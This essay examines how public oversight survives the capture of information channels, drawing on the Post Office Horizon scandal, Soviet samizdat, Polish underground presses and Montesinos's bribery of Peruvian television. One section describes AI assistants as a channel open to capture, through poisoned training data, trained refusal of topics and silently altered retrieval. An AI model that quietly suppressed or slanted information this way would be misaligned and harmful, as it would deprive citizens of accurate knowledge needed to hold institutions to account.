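# Keeping public oversight possible if AI-mediated information channels are captured

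## What public oversight needs from its information channels

Public oversight means that people outside a powerful institution find out what it has done, judge its conduct and hold it to account. Courts, legislatures and regulators do part of this work. The rest falls to citizens, reporters and campaigners, who seldom see the conduct themselves. They learn about it through information channels: newspapers and broadcasters, official records, archives, telephone and internet networks and, since the early 2020s, AI systems that answer questions. A government or company that controls those channels can weaken oversight without interfering with elections or courts.

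### The Post Office case and the five tasks

Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office, a state-owned British company, prosecuted more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who ran its local branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence typically came from Horizon, an accounting system run for the Post Office by the technology firm Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the sub-postmaster's contract required them to make up the difference. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, the independent body that examines possible wrongful convictions, explains in *Post Office ‘Horizon’ Cases* that the software had bugs that could show a shortfall, sometimes a large one, when no money was missing.

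Oversight of a wrong like this can be divided into five tasks: recording what happened, checking it, preserving it, spreading it, and acting on it together. The sub-postmasters had trouble from the first task onwards. Horizon gave them no way to dispute a figure, and they had to accept it before they could open the next trading period. Paper accounts would have left evidence in the branch, but Horizon left none that they could access. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in Wales, reported faults in 2000. In 2003 the Post Office ended his contract after he refused to accept liability for the shortfalls, according to a timeline in The Independent.

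Checking an institution's claims requires access to its information, and the Post Office limited that access. In 2012 it appointed a firm of forensic accountants, Second Sight, but withheld some of the information the firm asked for. Second Sight still concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be "systemically flawed from a user's perspective". A fuller check came only when 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court found in their favour on almost every point. The public inquiry that followed gives an idea of how much work a thorough check takes. By July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) had held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and disclosed about 274,604 documents.

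None of that is possible if the documents are gone. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office to gather all known Horizon faults in one place, and it set up a weekly conference call to do so. After the third call, Clarke learned that someone had ordered the minutes of an earlier one to be shredded. He also heard of advice that faults left out of the minutes did not have to be disclosed, and told the Post Office that this was wrong in law. The Court of Appeal's full judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) records this exchange. Records must be made as well as preserved, and declining to make them is safer for a wrongdoer than destroying them because there is never anything to find. Records are also lost through neglect. Seema Misra, whom the Post Office successfully prosecuted in 2010, recalled that a helpline's instructions had doubled a £200 shortfall in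 front of her trainer. When Second Sight took up her case, the Post Office answered that too much time had passed and that it had no transaction logs for her training period.

Spreading the story went better. The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009 and has since run more than 500 articles on the affair. Yet the magazine concedes in *Post Office scandal after a year in the mainstream* (2024) that pressure on the Post Office reached its present level only after a television drama. ITV, a commercial broadcaster, showed the four-part *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in the first week of January 2024. BBC News' *Post Office drama finale seen by more than 10 million* (2024) gives an average audience of 9.75 million on seven-day figures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, later put the last episode's audience at 14.7 million in *Tuning into YouTube*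 (2025), making the episode the third most watched programme of 2024.

On 10 January the prime minister announced a law to quash the convictions, and it came into force on 24 May. Until then, people had been clearing their names through the courts, a few at a time. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (Evennett, 2024), a briefing for the House of Lords, counts 983 convictions across all prosecutors, of which the courts had overturned 103 by late February 2024. The Institute for Government's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill* (2024) describes the bill as part of the response to "huge public pressure".

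The drama retold facts that the High Court had settled four years earlier, so new information cannot explain the change of pace. Kemi Badenoch, the minister responsible at the time, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the broadcast turned the matter from a "value for money question to a public perception question". She also said that officials were already working on compensation, a claim she had an interest in making. But she called their work too slow and agreed that it was "extremely disappointing" that a few nights of television had been needed.

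### Capture, chokepoints and redundancy

The Post Office controlled the evidence in this affair, although nobody silenced the British press. It investigated and prosecuted the alleged thefts while also being the supposed victim, and its own contractor ran the system that held the accounts the cases depended on. This is a case of capture, in which someone controls an information channel that should help hold them to account. Ownership is the most familiar means of capture, but law, bribery, threats and hidden technical changes can also achieve it.

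Capture is easiest at a chokepoint, a place that most information must pass through, because whoever controls it can block or alter what many people learn. The Post Office's call centre was a chokepoint for sub-postmasters across the country, who rang it about the same kind of trouble. Staff had instructions to tell each caller that nobody else was having problems, so a few people kept hundreds of witnesses from learning about one another.

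Someone who controls a chokepoint can use it in three different ways. The simplest is to block information, by jamming a station, closing a website or refusing to hand over a file. In January 2010 a Post Office disclosure officer listed an article about Horizon's integrity as sensitive because a defendant could use it to blame the system, although the defence had apparently supplied the article. People often notice when information has been blocked and ask what is missing.

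Flooding hides a damaging item among other material without removing it. If a leaked safety report appears on the same day as forty forged versions of it, a reader with half an hour to spare will probably give up on finding the real one. A trusted person or institution that sorts the material helps this reader more than another channel does, because the forgeries can spread through that channel too.

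Quiet alteration is the hardest of the three to detect because the channel looks the same afterwards. According to a timeline in PBS's *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, Michael Rudkin, a representative of the sub-postmasters' federation, visited Fujitsu in 2008, where an employee showed him how he could change branch accounts remotely. The next morning, Post Office auditors closed Rudkin's own branch and accused his wife of stealing £44,000. An account changed this way would have looked ordinary to a sub-postmaster, and only comparing it with a second copy outside Fujitsu's control could have revealed the change.

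That second copy is an example of redundancy, which means having more than one channel that can do the same job in case one is lost. The paper ledger had been such a channel. The Post Office presumably wanted better bookkeeping when it replaced the ledger with Horizon, but the change also removed a check on the Post Office itself.

### Common knowledge and the citizens' coordination problem

In the summary of its judgment in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the only explanation for the Post Office's long silence about Horizon's faults was a strong reluctance to say or do anything that might lead other sub-postmasters to know of them. The Post Office could deal with individual complaints more easily than with complainants who knew about each other.

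A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This is a much stronger condition than being widely known. Several hundred people may each be sure that their own till is right and the computer is wrong, yet assume that every colleague, neighbour and juror trusts the computer.

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a limit on power written into a constitution holds only if officials find it in their own interest to respect it. They will if they expect a breach to turn so many citizens against them that they lose office.

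But no citizen can carry out this threat alone. In the simplest case, there are two groups of citizens, and a ruler can stay in power with the support of either one. If the ruler wrongs the first group and only that group resists, the ruler survives and the resisters suffer for it. If both groups resist, the ruler falls. Each group's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. The ruler can make joint resistance less likely by treating the second group well, which leaves that group little reason of its own to resist.

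A citizen's decision to protest can depend heavily on whether she expects others to join. Suppose she gains 3 units if she protests and enough others come, loses 1 if too few do, and gains or loses nothing by staying at home. If *p* is her estimate of the chance that enough others will come, joining is worthwhile when 3*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or when *p* is above one quarter. If the government raises the penalty for a failed protest from 1 to 9, the condition becomes 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0, and *p* must exceed three quarters. She must now be much more confident that others will come, even though her knowledge of the government's conduct hasn't changed.

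Channels differ in how much of that assurance they supply. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido extend Weingast's argument to include information. They point out that not knowing whether others know is enough to stop people acting together. Television overcomes this because it informs everyone and lets them know that everyone else has been informed too. McMillan and Zoido offer this as one reason why Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief in the 1990s, paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times what he paid a judge or a politician. The Post Office case also fits this point about television. A reader of Computer Weekly in 2009 had no reason to think the neighbours had read the same article, but a viewer in January 2024 could be fairly confident that they had watched the same programme.

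Officials face a similar calculation. Rulers need administrators to carry out their orders. Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn's *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* shows that the strength of legal limits depends partly on whether administrators expect one another to carry out a ruler's illegal policy, and on whether they expect to be punished for it once the ruler has gone. An administrator who thinks every colleague will comply has little to gain by refusing.

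The coordination argument explains why most people wait, but it explains less well why anyone goes first. Bates refused to accept the shortfalls when he had no reason to expect others to join him, and seven people told their stories to a trade magazine. A few stubborn people with documents can keep recording, checking and preserving for years. Common knowledge is also not enough unless citizens agree that what they have all seen is wrong. The sub-postmasters were fortunate in this respect, because hardly any viewer stood to gain from leaving the convictions in place. In most disputes over political power, more people stand to gain from leaving a wrong in place.

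### Why counting channels misleads

Other things being equal, a public with many information channels is safer than one with few, but the advantage is often smaller than it looks because several channels can rely on the same source. In January 2012 the Post Office's board sought an assurance that there was nothing in the press criticism of Horizon, its accounting system. Part of the answer was that the business had won every criminal prosecution in which it had relied on the system's integrity. The Court of Appeal later observed that each successful prosecution appeared to reinforce Horizon's reliability, when every one of them had assumed that the Horizon data must be correct. The prosecutions therefore gave the board no independent confirmation that the system was reliable.

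The same mistake is possible with channels. If three channels each have a 10% chance of capture, independently of one another, the chance that all three are captured is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Adding a 5% chance of a single event that captures all three raises this to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%, which is some fifty times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several channels are lost at once because they depend on the same thing, such as one owner, one law, one cloud provider or one app store.

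The percentages are only illustrative, but they show that reducing a shared risk can protect oversight better than adding a channel. Adding a fourth channel of the same kind, exposed to the same shared event, lowers the figure from 5.1% to 5.0%. Keeping three channels and cutting the shared risk from 5% to 1% lowers it to 1.1%. Someone who wants to protect oversight should therefore check what the existing channels have in common before adding another.

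The calculation also overstates how much protection the surviving channels give, because it counts the public as safe whenever one channel remains. That is about right for preserving a document, since one copy is enough, but it is wrong for acting together. Computer Weekly was free to publish throughout, yet for nearly fifteen years its reporting was not enough to get the public to act together.

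### AI assistants as a channel

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in conversation or above search results, and people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a newspaper or a search engine. The model inside an assistant first learns from its training data, a large body of text and other material. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model responds, including what it refuses. For recent events, the assistant usually relies on retrieval, looking up current sources while composing an answer. Each of these stages is open to interference. An outsider can flood the web pages that models learn from, a developer can train a model to decline a subject, and a change to retrieval can drop a source without any sign of the omission in the answer.

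When the developer also runs the assistant on its own computers, it can make such a change for every user at once. It has less control over an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set by training) are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot later change, although the copy keeps any slant from its training. Several assistants may also share a cloud provider, training data or a government's rules, in which case they provide fewer independent channels than their number suggests. Assistants also answer each person in private. Two neighbours who ask about the same scandal do not know whether they received the same answer, so even an honest assistant may do little to create common knowledge.

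The public has reason to oversee the companies that build these systems and the governments that regulate and buy from them. A citizen who wants to know what an AI company did last month may well ask that company's own product. What happens to public oversight if these companies and governments also control how people learn about them?

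## Underground publishing in the Soviet bloc (samizdat), 1950s to 1991

The Soviet government came closer than most to controlling everything its citizens could learn about it. It owned the newspapers, broadcasters and publishing houses, and its censors read texts before publication. From the 1950s onwards, some readers in the Soviet bloc copied and passed on uncensored writing by hand. This writing was called samizdat, from the Russian for "self" and "publish".

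Most early samizdat was poetry and fiction. *Underground News in the USSR* (Brown, 2017) describes how it became more political in the mid-1960s, when observers at trials began to take notes in secret. Frida Vigdorova did so at the trial of the poet Joseph Brodsky in 1964. In 1966 others recorded the trial of the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuly Daniel, and Alexander Ginzburg compiled a "White Book" about it. In January 1968 a Moscow court sentenced Ginzburg to five years in a labour camp.

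### Typing and retyping

A reader who wanted to keep a samizdat text usually had to type it. She stacked several sheets of thin paper with carbon paper between them, rolled the stack into a typewriter and typed the whole text, hitting the keys hard enough to mark the bottom sheet. She then gave copies to people she trusted, some of whom typed it again.

The number of copies per typing depended on the paper and the typist. The editors of the Chronicle of Current Events, the best-known underground news bulletin, made one top copy and five carbons, according to *The “Chronicle” in Russian*, a short history on the website of the bulletin's English translation. *Collecting Contingency* (Telfer, 2024), citing the literary scholar Ann Komaromi, also describes a handful of copies at a time, with the bottom ones often nearly illegible. The most prolific typists could make up to 16, according to the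 historian Benjamin Nathans, as cited in Streaming Media's *Streaming and the Success of Our Hopeless Cause*.

If each typing makes six copies, the spread of a text depends on how many of the six reach someone who will retype it. If all six do, the second round of typing produces 36 copies and the third 216. If two do, the second round produces 12 and the third 24. If only one does, every round adds six copies, and if the average falls below one, the text eventually stops spreading. The police could therefore stop a text without finding every copy, by frightening enough of its readers out of retyping it.

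Typing was also slow. Early issues of the Chronicle had 10 to 30 pages, but by the early 1980s they had 150 to 200, according to Diena's *Soviet Samizdat's Flagship Publication Launched 40 Years*. At ten minutes a page, a typist would need five hours for a 30-page issue and thirty hours for a 180-page one. Over the same period, the number of issues fell from five or six a year to two or three. Even in 1972, the news was weeks old when it reached its first readers. Amnesty International's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1972) records that issue 25, dated 20 May, began to circulate in Moscow around 19 June.

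Each retyping could introduce new mistakes, unlike copying a digital file. In the notice *Chronicle's reliability & accuracy, '69* (1969), the editors told readers that the worst mistakes were in names, dates and numbers, because readers could not correct these from context as they could ordinary misprints. These details matter most in a record of arrests and trials. The damage may have been limited. A translator's note to the same text reports that two copies of one issue that reached the West differed only in spelling, but adds that such copies may have come from people close to the editors, in which case they had been retyped only a few times.

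Anyone in the chain could go to prison. The Russian criminal code banned anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda (Article 70) and the spreading of "knowingly false fabrications" that defamed the Soviet state (Article 190-1). Vera Chalidze, who retyped the Chronicle in Moscow in her twenties, told Brown that whenever she carried a copy, she feared that the police were following her and that she might be putting the next person in danger. Recruiting was also dangerous, because some new typists took the manuscript to the KGB, the Soviet security police, once they realised what it was.

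Samizdat had these drawbacks, but it also had almost no chokepoint. The police could close a printing house by seizing its press, but samizdat was typed on thousands of privately owned typewriters in flats across the country. Nathans compares suppressing it to whack-a-mole. Once a text had been retyped a few times, it was also very hard to destroy, because nobody, including its author, knew where all the copies were. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn learned that one of his novels had been circulating without his knowledge.

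### How the Chronicle gathered and checked its reports

The poet Natalia Gorbanevskaya edited the first issue of the Chronicle, dated 30 April 1968. It covered the trial of Ginzburg and three others, which the authorities had closed to the press and the public. The second issue listed many people who had lost their jobs, university places or party membership for signing petitions. Later issues reported searches, interrogations, conditions in the labour camps and the confinement of dissenters in psychiatric hospitals. Gorbanevskaya wanted restrained and precise language, and several people who worked on the bulletin after her were scientists with similar tastes.

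The Chronicle's editors could not print an address, so in *Human Rights Year continues, Dec 1968* (1968), a notice in the fifth issue, they told readers to pass news to whoever had given them their copy. That person would tell the person before, and so on back to the editors. The editors warned that anyone who tried to follow the chain in person would "be taken for a police informer". The same chain carried copies out and reports in, and most people in it knew only the people directly before and after them, so an ordinary reader under interrogation had few names to give.

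The Chronicle's coverage grew from 34 places in its first year to 233 within ten years, by the count of NeMoskva (2024), a Russian news outlet. But the coverage was uneven. Little news came from Latvia or Azerbaijan, and the only regular reports from Central Asia concerned Crimean Tatars in exile in Uzbekistan. Readers could learn a good deal about a region from the Chronicle's reports, but they could not assume that nothing had happened there if it printed none.

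Information was harder to check than to gather, because the editors could look up very few of the names and dates they received. They dealt with this partly by marking uncertain items as rumour and publishing corrections. In August 1970 they corrected a misspelt surname and an item that had called a defence lawyer a prosecutor. In March 1971 A Chronicle of Current Events corrected its August 1968 report that Czech newspapers had vanished from Moscow's bookstalls before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The papers had been selling out, but they stayed on sale until the day of the invasion. The correction weakened a story that suited the dissidents, which is some evidence that the editors cared about accuracy even when it was inconvenient.

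Amnesty International (1976) called the Chronicle "authentic and reliable", and Martin Dewhirst, who helped prepare it for broadcast on Radio Liberty, remembered very few factual mistakes. Both were outsiders with an interest in the material being true. The KGB had an interest in showing it was false and far better access to the facts, and one of its majors did point to inaccuracies in some items during an interrogation in 1972. In February 1973, three of the Chronicle's supporters refused to help the investigators, replying that no court had ever shown the information in a samizdat case to be false, let alone knowingly false.

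### Arrests and the gap of 1972 to 1974

Anonymity did not protect the editors for long. On 11 June 1968, six weeks after the first issue, the KGB told the party's Central Committee in a secret memorandum, now published as *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1968), that Gorbanevskaya, Pavel Litvinov, Pyotr Yakir and others were producing and circulating the Chronicle. The KGB arrested Gorbanevskaya in December 1969, and the authorities declared her unfit to stand trial and held her in psychiatric institutions until 1972. The Chronicle continued without her, although the KGB arrested someone on its staff about every two years.

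A more effective campaign began in January 1972 with searches and arrests in Moscow, Kiev, Vilnius and other cities, under the name "Case 24". That year the KGB arrested Yakir and Victor Krasin. Dewhirst says investigators threatened them with the death penalty. Both men broke down and began to give evidence. When people in a chain know only their neighbours, each can expose only a few others, but Yakir and Krasin were two of the best-connected people in the movement. According to *The Trial of Yakir & Krasin, Aug 1973* (1973), the Chronicle's own report, investigators questioned more than 200 people and the case files filled 150 volumes.

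Investigators brought suspects face to face with Yakir. In *Case 24 (part one)* (1972), the editors reported that D. Markov, from the town of Obninsk, had denied retyping the Chronicle until he was confronted with Yakir, and then admitted it. They also reported that when Yakir's daughter visited him in prison on 4 November 1972, he told her that every new issue would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and lead to more arrests. His investigators confirmed that new issues would lead to arrests and added that the people arrested would not necessarily be those who had worked on the issue.

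The KGB carried out this threat. On 3 January 1973 it arrested Irina Belogorodskaya, an engineer. According to the editors' account in *Case 24 (part two)* (1973), an investigator told her husband that the arrest was connected with the publication of issue 27, although the KGB knew she had not helped to produce it. An editor who had accepted the risk of prison for herself now had to decide whether to publish an issue that could send someone else there. The threat also meant that the KGB did not have to find out who had produced each issue.

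The editors stopped publishing for about 18 months. They explained why in *To readers of the “Chronicle”, December 1972* (1972), a statement at the head of issue 28, which bears that date but came out in May 1974. They had concluded that silence would itself assist a "tactic of hostages". Sergei Kovalyov, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich then held a press conference for foreign journalists, handed out the missing issues and identified themselves as the Chronicle's distributors. They may also have hoped to make it harder for the KGB to claim that it was looking for the culprits elsewhere. A fourth issue began to circulate on 22 May, just over two weeks after the first three, according to The Baltimore Sun's *Dissident newsletter defies Soviet police* (1974).

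The missing issues contained news that was more than a year old when they appeared, which suggests that, of the five tasks of oversight, samizdat was best at recording and preserving information. The threat of arrests stopped the editors from spreading reports, but people went on recording interrogations and keeping the notes. When publication resumed, the KGB's campaign against the Chronicle was among the events it documented in most detail.

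Kovalyov went to a labour camp for seven years. Khodorovich left the country under pressure in 1977, and Velikanova received five years in a camp and five of internal exile. In 1980 the KGB seized issue 59 when it was nearly ready. In November 1983 it arrested the last editor, Yury Shikhanovich, and issue 65 never circulated. Over fifteen years the editors had prepared 65 issues and circulated 63.

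### Foreign publishers and radio stations

Paper samizdat, including these reports, circulated almost entirely among educated people in Moscow and other large cities. A much larger audience learned of it after a copy left the country, a foreign organisation published it, and a radio station broadcast it back into the Soviet Union.

Some Western embassies carried copies out in their diplomatic bags, and travellers took others. Issue 33 circulated in Moscow in December 1974 and reached New York at the end of January, according to The New York Review of Books. Amnesty International published English translations. Khronika Press, founded in New York in 1973 by the exile Valery Chalidze and the American businessman Edward Kline, reprinted the Russian text. Russian readers called such foreign editions tamizdat, from the word for "over there", and some copies were brought back into the Soviet Union.

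A foreign publisher could also turn a text away. In 1968 a New York Times correspondent refused an essay on peace and intellectual freedom by Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, taking it for a forgery planted as a provocation. The Dutch newspaper Het Parool printed it first, and The New York Times followed on 22 July. Mario Corti, who later ran Radio Liberty's Russian service, tells this story in the Cold War Radio Museum's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*. He also recalls that some Western experts avoided citing samizdat because they might lose their Soviet visas.

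Radio Liberty, a US-funded station in Munich, set up a special unit in 1968 to handle samizdat texts. Its head, Peter Dornan, insisted on checking names, facts and quotations before a text went out. The station could check them because it subscribed to newspapers from all over the Soviet Union and kept files on Soviet officials. This meant that reports were checked a second time by people who had not written them and whom the KGB could not easily arrest. By the end of 1971 the station had selected and reproduced about 3,000 documents. Announcers read many of them out in full. The broadcast *Letters And Documents / Chronicle of Current Events. Issue 28* (1974) covered Issue 28 on 6 June 1974, a month after its release in Moscow.

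Soviet publications responded that Radio Liberty wrote some of the material itself. The historian Friederike Kind-Kovács does not make that charge, but she describes the Western stations as running a system of illegal circulation with agents on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Corti rejects this completely. He says the samizdat unit never obtained texts directly from the Soviet Union, and that émigrés, Amnesty International and scholars sent it documents, mostly as photocopies. He is defending his former employer, but others can examine the collection, which is now in a Budapest archive.

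Nobody could survey radio listeners inside the Soviet Union, so researchers at one of the Western stations interviewed about 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. A computer model then adjusted the results to approximate the whole adult population. *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) estimates that Western stations together reached around a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week during the 1980s. In 1979–80 the Voice of America reached 15%, the BBC 8%, Radio Liberty 7% and Germany's Deutsche Welle 5%. Soviet citizens allowed to travel abroad were hardly typical, and the researchers were measuring their own station's audience among the others. But surveys by Russian institutes in the early 1990s also found that roughly 30–40% of adults had listened to Western radio at some time.

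The Soviet authorities jammed Western broadcasts by transmitting noise or another programme on the same frequency. They jammed the Voice of America and the BBC on and off as relations with the West changed. From 1973 until August 1980, for example, they jammed neither. They jammed Radio Liberty continuously from its first day on the air in March 1953 until 22 November 1988. Listeners got round the jamming by adding extra short-wave bands to their radios or by tuning in from country cottages, where it was weaker. Jamming still reduced listening. About half of those questioned in the early 1980s said they tuned in less often than before August 1980. Radio Liberty's weekly reach rose from 10% in 1988 to 16.8% in the second half of 1989, after the jamming had stopped.

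These figures include everyone who heard anything at all on a station, so they overstate the audience for samizdat. The Voice of America had the most listeners, but it did not broadcast samizdat in this period, and during the détente of the 1970s it declined to read long extracts from Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*. Its listeners' supply of news about Soviet prisons therefore depended partly on American foreign policy. Still, by 1985 Radio Liberty reached 10% of adults each week, or about 20 million people, far more than typed copies could have reached. A young Moscow teacher who emigrated in 1975 told interviewers that he listened to samizdat on the radio because the texts never got through to him on paper.

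Radio spread reports better than it brought people together. Most listeners tuned in behind closed doors and windows, and few would have known how many neighbours were doing the same. Listeners passed on what they heard by word of mouth, but people are much less sure of what everyone else knows after talking with one trusted friend than after watching a national television broadcast.

### Underground printing in Poland after 1976

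In Poland the opposition reached large numbers of people in print. In June 1976 the police beat and arrested workers who had gone on strike over food prices, and that September a group of intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee (KOR) to help them. KOR's first bulletins were typed, like the Chronicle, but its supporters soon acquired duplicating machines. In 1977 Mirosław Chojecki and his colleagues set up an underground publishing house, NOWA, which produced books in runs of up to several thousand copies. *Robotnik* (The Worker), a paper for factory workers that began the same year, reached a print run of about 20,000 by 1980.

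Polish underground publishing grew again after the government imposed martial law in December 1981 and drove the independent trade union Solidarity underground. *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, a Solidarity weekly that appeared in Warsaw from 1982 to 1989, had print runs of up to about 80,000 copies. Typists making six copies at a time would have had to type an issue more than 13,000 times to produce that many. By 1989 underground publishers had produced thousands of books, pamphlets and periodical titles.

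Printing at this scale brought back weaknesses that typing avoids. A press is heavy and noisy, uses a lot of paper, and can be found and seized by the police. Polish publishers reduced the danger by splitting the work among teams who knew little about one another. Editors prepared the text, several print shops each produced part of the run, and other people distributed it. When police raided one shop, the publishers lost some equipment and some of that week's copies, but the paper still came out. They often printed with a screen stretched over a frame, which a team could build and replace cheaply.

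Money and politics also helped. Émigrés, Western trade unions and, in the 1980s, the American government paid for machines and supplies. In the late 1970s the Polish authorities owed large sums to Western banks and governments, so they had a reason to avoid mass trials. The Catholic Church offered meeting places outside the party's direct control. A Soviet editor in 1977 had none of these advantages, so it would be unfair to attribute the difference to a better choice of technology.

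Polish underground printing was also more directly connected to collective action. On 14 August 1980, activists gave several thousand leaflets to workers on their way to the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk. The signatories, who included the editors of a local underground workers' paper, called for the reinstatement of Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator whom the shipyard had just dismissed. The strike that began that morning led to Solidarity. Workers who took a leaflet on the tram could see others reading the same one, so they knew that the others had also learned of the dismissal.

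### The dispute over samizdat's effect

Several historians credit samizdat with creating an alternative public of people who read, argued and organised outside official institutions. H. Gordon Skilling made this case in *Samizdat and an Independent Society in Central and Eastern Europe* (1989). Komaromi and Josephine von Zitzewitz, whose work Telfer summarises, argue that Soviet samizdat formed new reading communities and social networks even when its authors did not set out to oppose the state.

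The Chronicle's history partly supports them. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, a dissident who later wrote a history of the movement, credited the Chronicle with first linking human-rights activists in different parts of the country to one another and to other dissident movements. Within a few years, activists in Ukraine and Lithuania started similar periodicals in their own languages. In *The “Chronicle” is Ten Years Old* (1978), the editors of the samizdat almanac Pamyat counted as part of the Chronicle everyone who sent in information or copied the text, and perhaps even those who only read it.

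The number of people involved is much less certain. A KGB report from around 1970, quoted in the Bukovsky Archive's *The Stalinist void*, gave a figure of about 300 identified participants in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities. The number of readers must have been considerably larger, but samizdat depended on leaving no record of them. Telfer considers samizdat's political impact probably impossible to determine.

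The best-known public protest of the Chronicle's first year had only eight participants, who went to Red Square that August to oppose the invasion of Czechoslovakia. More than 700 people had signed petitions about the Ginzburg trial, and many of them lost their jobs for it. Signing and demonstrating were both dangerous, but a demonstration also had almost no prospect of drawing a crowd.

Some samizdat writers blamed the movement itself. Nathans describes most Soviet dissidents as people who had grown up within the system and wanted to reform it by making the state obey its own laws. Abram Fet, a Novosibirsk mathematician, attacked this approach in an anonymous 1982 essay on Poland. He saw little point in arguing from laws that the government had never intended to apply. The editors of another samizdat journal, *Varianty*, wanted dissidents to form political organisations and offer workers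 a social programme, as the Poles had done.

Stephen Kotkin, with a contribution from Jan Gross, explains 1989 quite differently in *Uncivil Society* (2009). The title refers to the party officials, managers and police who ran the communist states, and Kotkin argues that they brought about their own collapse. They borrowed from the West to pay for imports and could not export enough to service the debt. They also lost confidence in their ability to compete, and they gave way once Moscow would no longer use force to protect them. Kotkin thinks historians have exaggerated the role of organised opposition nearly everywhere except Poland.

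The timing in the Soviet Union supports Kotkin's view. The KGB had crushed the Chronicle by the end of 1983, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began to loosen controls from above. Radio Liberty gained its largest audience after the leadership chose to stop jamming it. Fifteen years of samizdat reports had plausibly shaped what educated people, including some officials, expected from reform. But the surveys of radio listeners record only what people tuned in to, so they cannot show whether what they heard changed what officials did.

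Comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. East Germany and Romania had only small underground presses, and both governments fell within a few months of Poland's. Large crowds gathered in Leipzig in autumn 1989 without a mass opposition organisation to summon them. However, most East Germans could get independent news from West German television. The cases are also not independent, since by then East Germans and Romanians had seen the Polish government give way without Soviet intervention.

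Underground publishing was therefore not necessary for a communist government to collapse. In Poland, though, it probably affected how the collapse happened and who was ready to govern afterwards. Debt and a new wave of strikes in 1988 pushed the government towards negotiation, as one would expect from Kotkin's argument. But the government had someone to negotiate with because Solidarity had survived more than seven years underground with its own newspapers, printers and distributors. In the June 1989 election, Solidarity's candidates won every lower-house seat open to them and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Staff from *Tygodnik Mazowsze* had helped launch the campaign's legal daily newspaper, *Gazeta Wyborcza*, the month before.

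## Television bought by the government: Peru in the 1990s and Hungary since 2010

Adam Michnik, the first editor of *Gazeta Wyborcza*, had spent years opposing a government that owned the legal press. In 2000 he warned of a different danger, which he called the "Montesinos virus" and thought was the most common in today's democracies. He named it after the secret-police chief who ran much of Peru's government for President Alberto Fujimori. Peru still had elections, opposition parties, courts and privately owned television channels, but Montesinos was paying many of the people who ran them.

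### Montesinos's contracts and receipts

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 as a political novice. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution, but elections resumed in 1995 and he won again. By 1998 Montesinos's main aim was to get Fujimori a third term. Montesinos had a secret budget, as well as cash from the armed forces and the Interior Ministry. He kept careful records of what he spent, making people sign receipts and contracts and filming them taking the money. He could use the tapes to threaten anyone who might turn on him, including Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss him.

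McMillan and Zoido used these records to work out what each part of the system cost. Opposition politicians mostly received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and senior judges between $5,000 and $10,000. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month. In total, Montesinos spent less than $300,000 a month on the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress, about $250,000 on judges and more than $3 million on television. The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no amounts for 26 of those he reportedly bribed.

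The contract with Channel 2 ran from November 1999 to 9 April 2000, the day of the presidential election. For $500,000 a month, the channel's owners agreed to review every headline and news programme with Montesinos before it aired, and to get his written approval before airing any interview with a candidate. He could also veto any journalist. The contract required the news to go out at its usual time, so viewers had little sign that anything had changed.

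Montesinos also rewarded channels with state advertising and help with lawsuits and bank debts. The state became Peru's biggest advertiser, increasing its advertising spending by 52% between 1997 and 1999. One tabloid, *El Tío*, received $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline he wanted.

The government coerced one owner. In 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was the Israeli-born Baruch Ivcher, began broadcasting investigations, including one into Montesinos's income. The Interior Ministry stripped Ivcher of his Peruvian citizenship, which the law required of anyone who owned a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who depended on Montesinos. These actions set off demonstrations in Lima, and the US House of Representatives condemned them. Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court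 heard the case. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before he lost his citizenship.

### Why 17 politicians were enough but one channel was too many to lose

In 2000 Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bribed 17 of the other 69 members. He paid twelve to change parties, two more than he needed, and five to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. With two spare votes, no single member could demand more money by threatening to bring down the majority. Five Supreme Court judges decided each case by majority vote, so he needed only three of them.

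Buying only a majority of the television channels would have been much less useful to Montesinos. If four channels kept quiet about a scandal, the public could still learn of it from a fifth. Each owner could therefore demand a large part of what complete silence was worth to him, however many other channels he had already bought. Economists call this hold-up power. An opposition politician had almost none, because Montesinos could make the same offer to one of the other 68.

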